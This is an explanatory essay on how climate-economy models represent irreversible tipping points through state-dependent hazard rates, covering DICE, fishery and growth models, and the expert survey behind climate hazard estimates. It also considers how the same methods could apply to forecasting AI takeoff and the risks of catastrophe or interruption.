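# Tipping-point hazards in climate-economy models and their use for forecasting AI takeoff

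## Climate-economy models, hazard rates and AI takeoff models

Climate economists use integrated assessment models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of a warmer planet. Most of these models treat the damage from warming as a loss that grows smoothly with temperature. Some economists add an irreversible tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, that could occur in any year. The chance that it occurs in a given year is called the hazard rate, and it rises as the planet warms. Takeoff models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how fast AI capability grows once AI systems contribute to AI research. They usually show smooth growth too, although a disaster or a war could interrupt this growth. Whether the climate method suits AI forecasts depends on what it assumes about the event, and these assumptions are easiest to see by comparison with the simplest and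 best-known climate-economy model.

### DICE in outline

An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins an economy to a simplified physical or technical system so that each affects the other. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) describes three blocks: an economy that emits greenhouse gases, a climate that warms in response, and a damage module that converts warming into monetary losses. The standard example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. The United States and other governments have used it to put a price on emissions. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version.

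The model runs in five-year steps. Capital and labour produce output. Production emits carbon dioxide in proportion to output, less the share that the world pays to avoid. The carbon builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat, and the temperature follows with a lag. Warming then takes a cut of output:

damage share = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Here T is the warming above the preindustrial level and the two ψ's are fixed coefficients. The output left after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions goes to consumption and investment. Investment sets the next period's capital, and the cycle repeats. A hypothetical planner who can see the whole path chooses the savings and emission cuts that maximize the discounted sum of human well-being.

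Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that climate damage equals 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C of warming and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. In their model, warming reaches 3.6 °C in 2100 under current policies, with a loss of 4.4 percent of output, and 2.6 °C on the planner's best path, with a loss of 2.3 percent.

The output that governments care about most is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate it at $66 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 under current policies, and $50 on the best path, where an extra tonne does less harm because the world is cooler. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. A constant rate of 1 percent a year gives $485, and 5 percent gives $32. Some studies count tonnes of carbon instead of carbon dioxide. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $66 per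 tonne of carbon dioxide equals roughly $242 per tonne of carbon, and comparing estimates without converting the units gives an error of that factor.

### What a smooth damage function leaves out

The damage share at a given date depends only on the temperature at that date. If warming peaks at 3 °C and later falls back to 2 °C, the DICE formula gives a loss of 3.1 percent at the peak and about 1.4 percent afterwards, the same loss as in a world that never went above 2 °C. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, observe that most IAMs share this assumption, which makes damage smooth, predictable and reversible. Their counterexample is a melted glacier, which does not grow back when the warming reverses. The sea stays higher, so part of today's damage is due to past warming.

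A steeper damage curve would not make the losses permanent. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal to add a term that takes half of output at 6 °C. That loss would also disappear if temperatures fell again. To represent the glacier, a model needs a variable that changes when the ice is lost and stays changed, as well as some uncertainty about when the loss will happen. DICE is deterministic, so its planner knows from the first period how much damage every later temperature will do, but nobody knows this about ice sheets.

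Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the formula omits cumulative effects, such as those of prolonged warming on sea level, and does not reflect possible threshold damage. One percentage point of the 3.1 percent does account for tipping points, based on *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* by Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and colleagues (2021). But Barrage and Nordhaus spread that percentage point along the same quadratic curve as the other damage and do not model a tipping event, so the tipping damage also disappears when the planet cools.

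### Tipping points, regime shifts and hazard rates

Definitions of a tipping point differ on whether the change must be permanent. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines it as a threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", where "often" allows for changes that reverse. The *tipping point* entry from IPBES, the corresponding body for biodiversity, is stricter and says the system does not return to its initial state even if the drivers of the change abate. The models discussed here need the stricter definition.

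The definition in Global Tipping Points (2023) explicitly includes changes that are not abrupt. The transition time is the time between the triggering of a tipping event and its full damage. The Greenland ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about seven metres, and Cai and colleagues cite a rate of at most 0.5 to 1 metre a century once it tips, so its transition time would be seven centuries or more.

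Ecologists also speak of regime shifts. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #2 Regime shifts* (2016) gives the example of coral reefs taken over by algae and sponges, a large and persistent change that follows a switch in the dominant feedbacks. In an economic model, a regime shift is a lasting change in the rules by which the modelled system evolves, or in the level of one of its stocks. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018) model both kinds in *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes*. In their main case, productivity drops permanently by a fixed fraction, 20 percent in the simulations. In a variant, the shock destroys part of the capital stock. They call this shock recoverable because the rules stay the same and saving can rebuild the lost capital.

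Neither shock has a known date. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To turn it into a probability, let S(t) be the chance that nothing has happened by time t. Over a short interval Δt this chance shrinks by the fraction h(t)Δt, so S falls at the rate h(t)S(t). The solution is S = exp(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard over the period. The probability that the event has happened is the remainder:

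P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 50 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.25, so the probability that the event occurs in that period is P = 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22 percent. Adding the annual rates would give 25 percent, which is slightly too high because a later year adds risk only if the event hasn't already happened. At 2 percent a year over the same period, addition would give 100 percent instead of the correct 63 percent.

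A hazard rate that changes with a variable in the model, such as temperature or AI capability, is a state-dependent hazard. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assume, for illustration, 2.5 percent a year at 826 billion tonnes of atmospheric carbon and 6.7 percent at double that amount. If the hazard climbs in a straight line from the lower value to the higher over 50 years, it averages 4.6 percent, the cumulative hazard is 2.3, and the probability is about 90 percent. (They print 91 percent, next to a formula whose slope is half of what their own endpoints require.)

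### State hazard and step hazard

So far the hazard has depended on the system's state, but it may also depend on movement between states. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry credits this distinction to philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds it into a model of AI development.

State hazard is risk that accrues for each unit of time spent at a given level of temperature or capability. A family living on a flood plain faces state hazard, and its cumulative hazard over twenty years is twice that over ten. Step hazard is risk that accrues for each unit of increase in temperature or capability, whatever the speed. Someone walking out onto a frozen pond faces step hazard, because each new metre of ice may be too thin and walking slowly doesn't reduce the number of metres to cross.

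In symbols, let x be the temperature or the capability level, a(x) the state hazard and b(x) the step hazard. The hazard rate at any moment is a(x) + b(x)·dx/dt, and adding it up over the whole path gives

H = ∫ a(x) dt + ∫ b(x) dx

The second term no longer depends on time. Suppose, for illustration, that the state hazard is 0.5 percent a year and the step hazard is 10 percent per degree. One degree of warming over 20 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.10 + 0.10, or a probability of 18 percent. The same warming over 40 years gives 0.20 + 0.10, which raises the probability to 26 percent.

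Climate policy mostly avoids this result, because lower emissions change how far the planet warms as well as how fast. Takeoff models often fix the end point and let only the pace vary, so the split between the two hazards matters much more. Gan adds a third ingredient, safety knowledge, which accumulates with research and scales down both hazards. Without something like this, delay in reaching a fixed level of capability could only add danger.

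If the temperature or the capability level stops rising, the step hazard ends at once, but the state hazard continues. The hazard in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw is purely a state hazard. If carbon were held at 826 billion tonnes permanently, the hazard would still be 2.5 percent a year, and the climate would eventually tip.

### AI takeoff models

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability grows once AI contributes to AI research. Its three main inputs are compute, algorithms and research labour. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Research labour improves the algorithms, and is at first human and later increasingly automated.

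*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, summarises how earlier models connect these inputs. The earlier modellers divide AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much compute it takes to automate each share of them. Research effort depends on the share of tasks automated and on the compute available for experiments and for running the automated researchers. A growth equation converts that effort into software efficiency. Software efficiency times training compute gives "effective compute", which determines how many more tasks AI can take over. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, adds rising human investment to the same loop.

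Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compresses the loop into one line:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is installed compute, and x is now the share of it used for capability research. The exponent ε represents diminishing returns; at Gan's value of one half, quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of progress. The factor φ(F) represents feedback, as better models make research more productive, and Gan has it grow tenfold from F = 0 to F = 1. With compute doubling every six months, his illustrative takeoff lasts 18 months, a length he takes from the AI Futures Project. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

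Takeoff models resemble DICE closely enough that Epoch AI, a research institute, calls GATE, its model of investment, compute and automation, an integrated assessment model. But DICE has a negative feedback loop, in which growth causes warming that holds back growth. The loop in a takeoff model is positive, because more capable AI speeds up the research that raises capability.

Takeoff models usually assume that compute grows without interruption. In Gan's version, K rises exponentially whatever the lab does, so a lab that stops capability research for a year returns to four times as many chips. This assumption fits the record so far, as compute for training AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But fifteen or so years without an interruption are weak evidence that none will occur. By the formula above, with an interruption hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance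 of seeing no interruption in fifteen years would still be 47 percent.

### Catastrophe hazard and interruption hazard

A forecaster could attach a hazard rate to two different kinds of event. The catastrophe hazard is the hazard rate of a disaster caused by AI itself. The interruption hazard is the hazard rate of an event that cuts the compute or research capacity available for AI progress, such as a war that stops chip shipments, a failure in the supply of power or equipment, or a government-imposed pause. The comparison with climate differs for the two.

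Gan's treatment of catastrophe closely resembles that of climate-economy models in form, but the evidence behind it is weaker. By catastrophe he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and he explicitly treats it as environmental economists treat catastrophes. The risk rises with a quantity that grows inside the model, which is capability instead of temperature, and the people driving that growth can change the risk by changing what they do. Glaciologists can study physics and past climates, but there are no past cases of irreversible loss of control from which to estimate a rate. Gan takes his 75 percent figure for a full-speed takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents it as a scenario input.

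Interruptions to AI development fit the climate models less closely. Those models assume that the hazard depends on the state of the system, and whether this holds for interruptions is an open question. The chance of an earthquake under a chip factory does not depend on how capable the latest AI model is. The chance of other triggers might, since a government has more reason to order a halt, or a rival state to attack, when AI systems become more powerful.

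The loss also differs, because destroyed chips resemble the recoverable capital loss in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw more than a permanent fall in productivity. In Gan's equation, losing half of all compute cuts the pace of progress to 71 percent of its previous level. If compute still doubles every six months, the stock recovers in six months. Losing the chip factories would be more serious, because it would reduce the growth rate of compute and not just its level. Either loss would mainly make the forecast date later.

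A takeoff model should treat the interruption hazard and the catastrophe hazard separately, because a higher interruption hazard can accompany a lower catastrophe hazard. For example, a government might force a pause to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and that pause would still count as an interruption. A single figure for the "risk" of a takeoff would hide this difference.

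## Theory: how a state-dependent hazard changes the best policy

The threat of a permanent loss can make a sensible planner more or less cautious. A community that fears the collapse of its fishery might catch less to keep the stock healthy, or it might catch as much as it can while there are still fish. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s. The best choice depends on whether the planner's actions change the hazard and on how much an extra unit of the stock matters after the loss.

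### The planner's problem

Suppose a planner gains from an activity, such as burning fossil fuel, that adds to a stock S, such as carbon in the atmosphere. (S was the survival probability in the previous section; from here on it is the stock.) The stock decays at rate δ, and a larger stock raises the hazard h(S) of an event that leaves the world permanently worse off. Let V₁(S) be the value of the whole future under the best policy if the event has not yet happened, and V₂(S) the same value if it has.

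Over a short interval Δt, the event happens with probability hΔt. The expected value of the future at the end of the interval is (1 − hΔt)V₁ + hΔtV₂, which is V₁ minus hΔt(V₁ − V₂). So the threat costs the planner h(V₁ − V₂) per year. Together with the ordinary costs and benefits, this gives the Bellman equation, the condition that the best plan satisfies at every moment:

r·V₁(S) = max over e of { u(e, S) + V₁′(S)·(e − δS) − h(S)·[V₁(S) − V₂(S)] }

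Here r is the discount rate and e is emissions per year. The equation resembles the pricing of a share. The left side is the yearly return an investor would require on an asset worth V₁. On the right, u(e, S) is the dividend, which is this year's benefit from emissions less any ordinary damage from the carbon stock. The next term is the change in the asset's value as the carbon stock grows. It multiplies the stock's yearly growth, e − δS, by V₁′, the value of one more unit of carbon, which is negative because carbon does harm. The last term is the expected loss from the event. If the future is worth 100 before the event and 80 after it, a hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives an expected loss of 0.5 a year.

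Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, derive an equation of this form for a fishery.

### Why the planner slows down or speeds up

The planner emits until the benefit of one more tonne equals −V₁′, the harm that the tonne does to the future. Call this harm the price of a tonne, τ₁. To see how the threat changes the price, differentiate the expected loss with respect to the stock:

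h′(S)·[V₁ − V₂] + h(S)·[V₁′ − V₂′]

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, call the part with h′ the marginal hazard effect. It is always a reason to emit less, because an extra tonne makes the event more likely. The other part, which they call the differential welfare impact, can have either sign. If an extra tonne does more harm after the event than before it, the planner has a reason to emit less now and enter the bad regime with a smaller stock. If it does less harm after the event, the planner has a reason to emit more.

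When the stock has settled at a constant level, the Bellman equation gives the price directly:

τ₁ = (d + h′·[V₁ − V₂] + h·τ₂) / (r + δ + h)

In this formula, d is the ordinary yearly damage from one more tonne, and τ₂ is the price of a tonne after the event. If, for example, d is $2 and r and δ add up to 4 percent a year, the price without any threat is 2/0.04, or $50. Suppose there is also a fixed hazard of 4 percent a year, so that h′ is zero. If the event doubles the ordinary damage, a tonne costs $100 afterwards, and today's price rises to (2 + 4)/0.08, or $75. If the event instead destroys everything, τ₂ is zero because extra carbon can do no harm afterwards. Today's price then falls to 2/0.08, or $25, so the worse event leads to a laxer policy.

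This changes if the hazard rises with the stock. In the case of total destruction, the price returns to $50 when the added risk from one more tonne costs the planner $2 a year. If it costs more than $2, the planner is more careful than without the threat.

### From nuclear waste to the greenhouse effect

In environmental economics, this line of research began with nuclear power. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) models a society that uses nuclear energy while radioactive waste accumulates. When the waste exceeds a critical level, utility falls to zero and stays there until the waste drops back below that level. The critical level is drawn at random, independently at each moment, so a given amount of waste carries the same risk however long society has lived with it.

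In the usual pollution models of the time, the best plan led to one steady level of pollution. Cropper showed that the threat of catastrophe can produce several steady levels, or none. Several are possible because, beyond the most likely critical level, each further unit of waste adds less risk than the one before. A clean-up may therefore not be worth its cost for a heavily polluted society, even though a cleaner society with the same preferences would stay clean.

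In Cropper's other model, the catastrophe is irreversible. A society mines a resource without knowing how much there is, and consumption ends for good when the resource runs out. If the society knew the size of the reserves, it would consume a little less each year. When it doesn't know, its best policy may be to consume more each year, and it may even use up the resource faster than it would if it knew. The risk in this model is a step hazard, because only further mining can trigger the catastrophe.

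William Reed then found a way to turn the random problem into a deterministic one. The planner multiplies each year's benefit by the probability that the event has not yet happened, then solves the resulting problem by standard methods. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) studied an irreversible catastrophe whose hazard rises or stays constant as pollution builds up.

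De Zeeuw and Zemel (2011), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, explain why results of this kind are ambiguous. Clarke and Reed's catastrophe is a "doomsday" event, after which nothing of value remains. V₂ is therefore zero, and the hazard adds to the discount rate, which makes the planner impatient. The wish to avoid the event works against this impatience. The threat of doomsday reduces pollution if an extra tonne raises the hazard by a larger percentage than it lowers the value of the future. Otherwise, the threat increases pollution.

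Tsur and Zemel (1996) kept the hazard but changed its source. According to Muttoni's *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point* (2023), the event in their model occurs when pollution crosses an unknown critical level, and it imposes a one-time penalty. (Muttoni puts Cropper in the same group, but Cropper says explicitly that the randomness in the pollution model is not ignorance.) Lemoine and Traeger add that the planner learns, because any level that pollution has already reached must be safe. Reducing pollution therefore removes no risk, and raising it to a new high adds some, so for a range of pollution levels the planner does best to keep pollution where it is.

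### Four cases in a fishery

By 2010, some models supported caution and others supported haste, but the models differed in several ways at once. Polasky and colleagues separated two of these differences. The first is whether the event wipes out the fish stock s or leaves it intact and changes the system's dynamics, so that the fish reproduce more slowly. The second is whether the hazard is fixed or depends on the stock. Unlike carbon, fish are beneficial, so the hazard falls as the stock rises. On a coral reef, for example, grazing fish make a takeover by algae less likely.

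Without a threat, the best stock satisfies the "golden rule" G₁′(s) = r, where G₁(s) is the natural growth of the stock. At that point one more fish in the water yields exactly what its price would earn in interest. With a threat, and with p as the price of fish, the rule becomes

G₁′(s) = r + h(s)·[1 − V₂′(s)/p] + h′(s)·[V₁(s) − V₂(s)]/p

A fuller fishery grows more slowly at the margin, so a higher right side means a smaller stock and heavier fishing. The table gives the rule and an example for each case. The examples use the growth curves that Polasky and colleagues plot, in which the slower-growing fishery can hold a quarter fewer fish. The other numbers are illustrative. The interest rate and the fixed hazard are both 5 percent a year. The state-dependent hazard falls as the fishery fills, either slightly, from 5.5 percent when empty to 4.5 percent when full, or steeply, from 10 percent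 to zero. Without a threat, the planner would keep the fishery 47.5 percent full.

| Event | Hazard | Rule for the best stock | Effect of the threat | Best stock in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock collapses | Fixed | G₁′ = r + h | Faster use | 45.0% |
| Stock collapses | Depends on stock | G₁′ = r + h + h′G₁/(r + h) | Ambiguous | 46.2% (slight) or 58.7% (steep) |
| Dynamics change | Fixed | G₁′ = r | None | 47.5% |
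| Dynamics change | Depends on stock | G₁′ = r + h′(V₁ − V₂)/p | Caution | 47.8% (slight) or 50.3% (steep) |

When the hazard of collapse is fixed, the planner can do nothing to prevent it, and any fish left in the water may be lost. It is therefore best to catch more now, just as the risk of fire leads a forest owner to cut timber sooner. If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the planner also has a reason to leave more fish. In the example, the planner fishes more than it would without the threat when the hazard depends slightly on the stock, and much less when the dependence is steep. Polasky and colleagues expect intermediate results for a partial collapse, the category a loss of compute would fall into.

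A change in dynamics does not destroy the existing fish stock, so the planner has no reason to harvest faster. If the hazard is fixed, the planner also gains nothing by harvesting less, and does best to manage the fishery as if no change would occur and adjust if one does. If the hazard depends on the stock, only the marginal hazard effect remains, and it always makes the best policy more cautious.

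Polasky and colleagues acknowledge that the "no effect" result depends on a simplification. In their model, the price of fish is constant however large the catch, and the planner can land any quantity at once. A surplus fish is therefore worth its price, p, both before and after the event, so the differential welfare impact is zero.

De Zeeuw and Zemel drop this simplification. In their model, damage grows with the square of the pollution stock, and the event permanently raises the damage coefficient. Each extra tonne therefore does more damage after the event, so the planner pollutes less even when the hazard is fixed. The best steady level of pollution then lies between the level without a threat and the level after the event. If the hazard rises steeply enough with pollution, the planner keeps the stock below even the best post-event level.

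De Zeeuw and Zemel also compare two ways to model an extreme catastrophe. As the damage coefficient after the event grows without limit, the best level of pollution falls towards zero. If the event instead sets all future value to zero, a fixed hazard leads to more pollution than no hazard. In this doomsday version, the planner loses whatever the world was worth, and a dirty world is worth less, so pollution reduces the loss. At very high pollution, the value of the future is negative, so the planner would welcome the event. They conclude that economists should treat policy advice from doomsday models with care. The formula for τ₁ supports this conclusion, because the choice of V₂ can change the direction of the policy as well as its strength.

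### A permanent fall in productivity

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015), in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, put the same kind of hazard into a growth model. Unlike a fishery, the model economy has factories and savings, and its people dislike sudden drops in consumption. They find that the planner should respond to the threat of a permanent fall in productivity with both a carbon tax and extra saving.

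The carbon tax lowers the chance of the event. If carbon does no ordinary damage, the price formula above reduces to its middle term:

carbon tax = h′·[V₁ − V₂] / (r + δ + h)

(Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also divide by the value of an extra dollar of consumption, to express the tax in money.) In this sense, the tax is proportional to the marginal hazard h′, which is how much one more tonne raises the hazard. If the hazard is high but fixed, the tax is zero, because lower emissions would not make the event less likely.

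The extra saving softens the blow. After the event people are poorer, so an extra dollar is worth more to them, and capital saved beforehand pays off just when they need it. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw express this as a precautionary return θ, which the planner adds to the ordinary return on capital:

θ = h·[U′(C after) / U′(C before) − 1]

U′(C) is the value of an extra dollar when consumption is C. With the degree of risk aversion in the main simulations, a 10 percent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 23 percent more. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, that makes θ about 0.9 percent a year. Unlike the tax, θ depends on the hazard itself, so a fixed hazard still justifies extra saving. In a doomsday scenario that makes capital worthless, θ equals −h and the planner saves less than without the threat.

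The 2018 version of the model includes results for a tipping event that cuts productivity by 20 percent. If there is no ordinary damage, the long-run tax is $22 or $57 per tonne of carbon dioxide, depending on the shape of the hazard function. Adding ordinary damage raises the tax to $55 or $71, compared with about $15 if the planner ignores tipping. Most of the difference comes from the h′ term, which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the risk-averting part of the tax. The τ₂ term is the "raising-the-stakes" part, which covers the damage that today's carbon will do after the event.

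A recoverable catastrophe of similar size has much less effect on the tax. If the event destroys 20 percent of the capital stock, the economy can rebuild, so V₁ − V₂ is small and the tax rises only from $15.4 to $18.5. A sudden 20 percent increase in atmospheric carbon, which also fades with time, gives a tax of $17. The planner still saves more to prepare for the capital loss, building up $433 trillion of capital instead of $378 trillion. This larger economy burns more fuel, so the planet ends up slightly warmer than if the planner had ignored the threat.

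Extra capital is a general form of insurance, but a planner might instead buy protection against the specific event, such as higher dikes. De Zeeuw and Zemel let their planner pay in advance for a lower damage coefficient after the event. The planner buys this protection at once if it is cheap, waits until pollution has built up if the price is intermediate, and never buys it if it is very expensive. When a later purchase is worthwhile, the planner pollutes more even before buying, because the prospect of protection lowers τ₂.

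The saving result also depends on the transition time. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw report that θ turns negative if the damage arrives long enough after the tipping event. In that case, people save less before the event, and their consumption jumps up when it happens.

### One planner, a known hazard and a single event

All of these models assume a single planner who controls the whole stock. Muttoni, who adds a tipping point to a version of DICE, concedes that this may be unrealistic but defends it as a benchmark for setting carbon taxes. The size of the carbon tax depends heavily on this assumption. At a given stock of carbon, if ten equal countries each counted only their own losses, each would set a tax roughly a tenth of the planner's. The case for extra saving depends less on the assumption, since a country that saves protects its own consumption whatever the others do.

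The planner also knows the hazard function, including its slope, which is a strong assumption about an event that has not happened. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's taxes of $22 and $57 come from two hazard functions that agree at today's carbon stock and at double that stock. One is a straight line between these points, and the other is a curve that starts flat and steepens. Knowing the correct hazard at both points would therefore still leave the tax uncertain by a factor of more than two. An error in the hazard's level can matter less. When van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw halve the hazard at every carbon stock, the required tax hardly changes, partly because a lower hazard also means less discounting of the future loss. However, the precautionary return falls considerably.

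A planner who is unsure of the odds might be more careful. Lemoine and Traeger model this as ambiguity aversion, an extra dislike of risks whose probabilities are uncertain. In theory, ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the carbon tax, and in their simulations it raises the tax slightly. A planner might also learn about the hazard over time, but Polasky and colleagues note that their hazard-rate approach leaves this out.

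Finally, the event usually happens only once in these models. Polasky and colleagues expect a model with several events to be harder to solve but to follow the same logic, and de Zeeuw and Zemel say much the same about events that recur. Muttoni is more worried, because one climate tipping point is likely to trigger others. If the first event raises the hazard of the next, V₂ is lower than in a single-event model, so the gap V₁ − V₂ is wider and the risk-averting part of the carbon tax should be higher.

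## Expert judgment and physical evidence: where climate hazard rates come from

The planners in the previous section know the hazard function, but a modeller has to estimate it. An insurer can estimate the rate of house fires by counting past fires, but modern records contain no collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, let alone several at different temperatures. Abrupt climate changes during the last ice age inform what scientists believe, but they happened in a much colder world and don't give a rate per degree of warming from today's level.

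Climate models provide only some of the evidence needed to estimate hazard rates for tipping points. *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (Lam and Majszak, 2022) argues that the models may lack important feedbacks and that modellers tune them to observations that may contain no tipping. It adds that modellers tend to discard simulations that show abrupt changes, which biases the remaining ones towards stability. Most papers on tipping points therefore rely on expert judgment, and very often on the same survey.

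### The survey behind the rates

For that survey, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, put a computer questionnaire to 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006. Nine of them declined to give any probabilities, so the results rest on 43. The scientists chose which events to comment on and rated their own expertise on each. Five events made it into the main analysis:

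| Event | Definition | Experts who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and cold deep water south | Permanent end of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea, and at least 80% less deep water flowing over the Greenland-Scotland ridge | 16 |
| Melting of the Greenland ice sheet | Greenland becomes largely ice-free | 13 |
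| Disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | At least half turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 |
| Shift in El Niño | The tropical Pacific moves towards a lasting El Niño-like state | 10 |

Each expert considered three temperature corridors, or ranges of possible warming between 2000 and 2200. The low corridor stays below 2 °C, the medium one ends between 2 and 4 °C, and the high one ends above 4 °C. The experts assessed whether the event would be triggered. An event counted as triggered if the transition had begun or become inevitable, so an ice sheet could count as tipped in 2200 with most of its ice still in place.

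The experts gave a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Kriegler and colleagues interpret the range in terms of bets. Its lower end is the most an expert would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, and its upper end is the least the expert would accept to sell one. Someone with no idea would answer "0 to 1". To discourage overconfidence, the questionnaire asked experts to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their answers. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, but nobody pressed them to agree.

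The experts' estimates differed, and a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. For Greenland, some experts put the upper end at 0.9 even in the low corridor, while one thought that the melting could probably still be avoided in 2200 however much the planet warmed. On El Niño they split into two groups, partly according to which climate models they trusted. They agreed much more about the direction, and all but one gave probabilities that rose or stayed the same from one corridor to the next.

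Kriegler and colleagues then combined the answers into the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. With equal weight on each expert, the lower bound is 10 percent in the low corridor, 36 percent in the medium and 69 percent in the high. If each expert's weight can vary between zero and twice the equal weight, the lower bounds fall to 0, 16 and 56 percent. The upper bounds are close to 100 percent in almost every case, and Kriegler and colleagues call them uninformative.

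They acknowledge that even the lower bound has weaknesses. Scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part, and being asked about an event can make it seem more likely. The answers also reflect what scientists knew in 2006.

### From a cumulative probability to 0.0025 a year

A model that runs year by year needs a hazard rate, but the survey gives only the probability that something has tipped by 2200. For DSICE, a version of DICE with random tipping, Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015) converted one to the other in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy*. They solved P = 1 − exp(−H) for H, where P is the probability of tipping by a given date and H is the cumulative hazard up to that date.

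They began with the middle of the medium corridor, which reaches about 3 °C in 2200. For this corridor they took the experts' range to be 37 to 100 percent. They cut off the top 9.45 percentage points, matched 37 percent with 2 °C of warming and 90.55 percent with 4 °C, and assigned the midpoint, 63.78 percent, to 3 °C. This gives the cumulative hazard:

H = −ln(1 − 0.6378) = 1.016

Next they assumed that the hazard rises in a straight line with warming, h = b·w, where w is the warming above the level at which the hazard starts. The cumulative hazard is then b times the number of "degree-years", the sum of w over all the years. As a simplified example, suppose that w climbs steadily from zero in 2000 to 3 °C in 2130 and stays there until 2200. The climb contributes 3 × 130/2 = 195 degree-years and the plateau 3 × 70 = 210, a total of 405. The rate is therefore

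b = 1.016/405 = 0.0025

which is the figure that Lontzek and colleagues report. At 1 °C of warming, the chance of tipping is 0.25 percent a year, and at 2 °C it is 0.5 percent. The path matters as well as its end point. If the warming rose in a straight line all the way to 2200, there would be only 300 degree-years, and the same expert probability would imply a rate of 0.0034.

Lontzek and colleagues use this rate to simulate 10,000 futures under their best policy and find that tipping has begun by 2050 in about 2.5 percent of them, by 2100 in 13.5 percent and by 2200 in 48 percent. Their main text counts warming from the year 2000, but the formula in their supplement starts the hazard at 1 °C above the 1900 level, a few tenths of a degree higher. The published probabilities fit the supplement. If warming passes that mark in 2015 and continues at 0.016 °C a year, a rate of 0.0025 gives 2.4,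 13.5 and 50 percent for the same three dates. If the hazard starts at the year-2000 level instead, a quarter of a degree lower, the same warming gives 5, 18 and 55 percent, which roughly doubles the risk by 2050.

The weakest step is the choice of 63.78 percent. No expert gave this number. It is the midpoint between a cautious lower bound of 37 percent and an upper bound of 90.55 percent, which could not be determined precisely from the survey. Lontzek and colleagues report rates from 0.0018 to 0.0041 for the medium corridor, a range that is narrow partly because they paired the low probability with the cool path and the high probability with the warm one. On the simplified 3 °C path above, 37 percent gives a rate of 0.0011 and 90.55 percent gives 0.0058. The 16 percent bound, which they set aside, gives 0.0004.

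### How the assumed form changes the rate

The straight line is also a modeling choice. The table shows four forms of hazard applied to the simplified path, each scaled to match the experts' probability of 64 percent in 2200.

| Form of the hazard | Annual hazard at 1 °C | Annual hazard at 3 °C | Tipped by 2050 | Tipped by 2100 | Tipped by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.51% | 0.51% | 22% | 40% | 64% |
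| Proportional to warming | 0.25% | 0.75% | 7% | 25% | 64% |
| Proportional to warming squared | 0.10% | 0.90% | 2% | 16% | 64% |
| Step hazard: risk per degree of new warming | 0.78% | zero, as warming has stopped | 32% | 54% | 64% |

The experts' figure for 2200 is compatible with either a 2 percent or a 32 percent chance of tipping by 2050, and the difference matters a great deal to a planner who discounts the future. The slope of the hazard also differs between the two cases, and so does the risk-averting part of the carbon tax, which is zero when the hazard is constant.

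Lontzek and colleagues defend a straight-line relationship between warming and hazard by comparing the corridors. The average experts' answers imply a rate of about 0.003 in the low corridor and 0.0025 in the other two. If the experts had believed the hazard grows with the square of warming, a straight-line fit would have given a rate roughly five times as high in the high corridor as in the low one. This is reasonable evidence against a steep curve, although the low corridor alone allows any rate from 0.001 to 0.0053.

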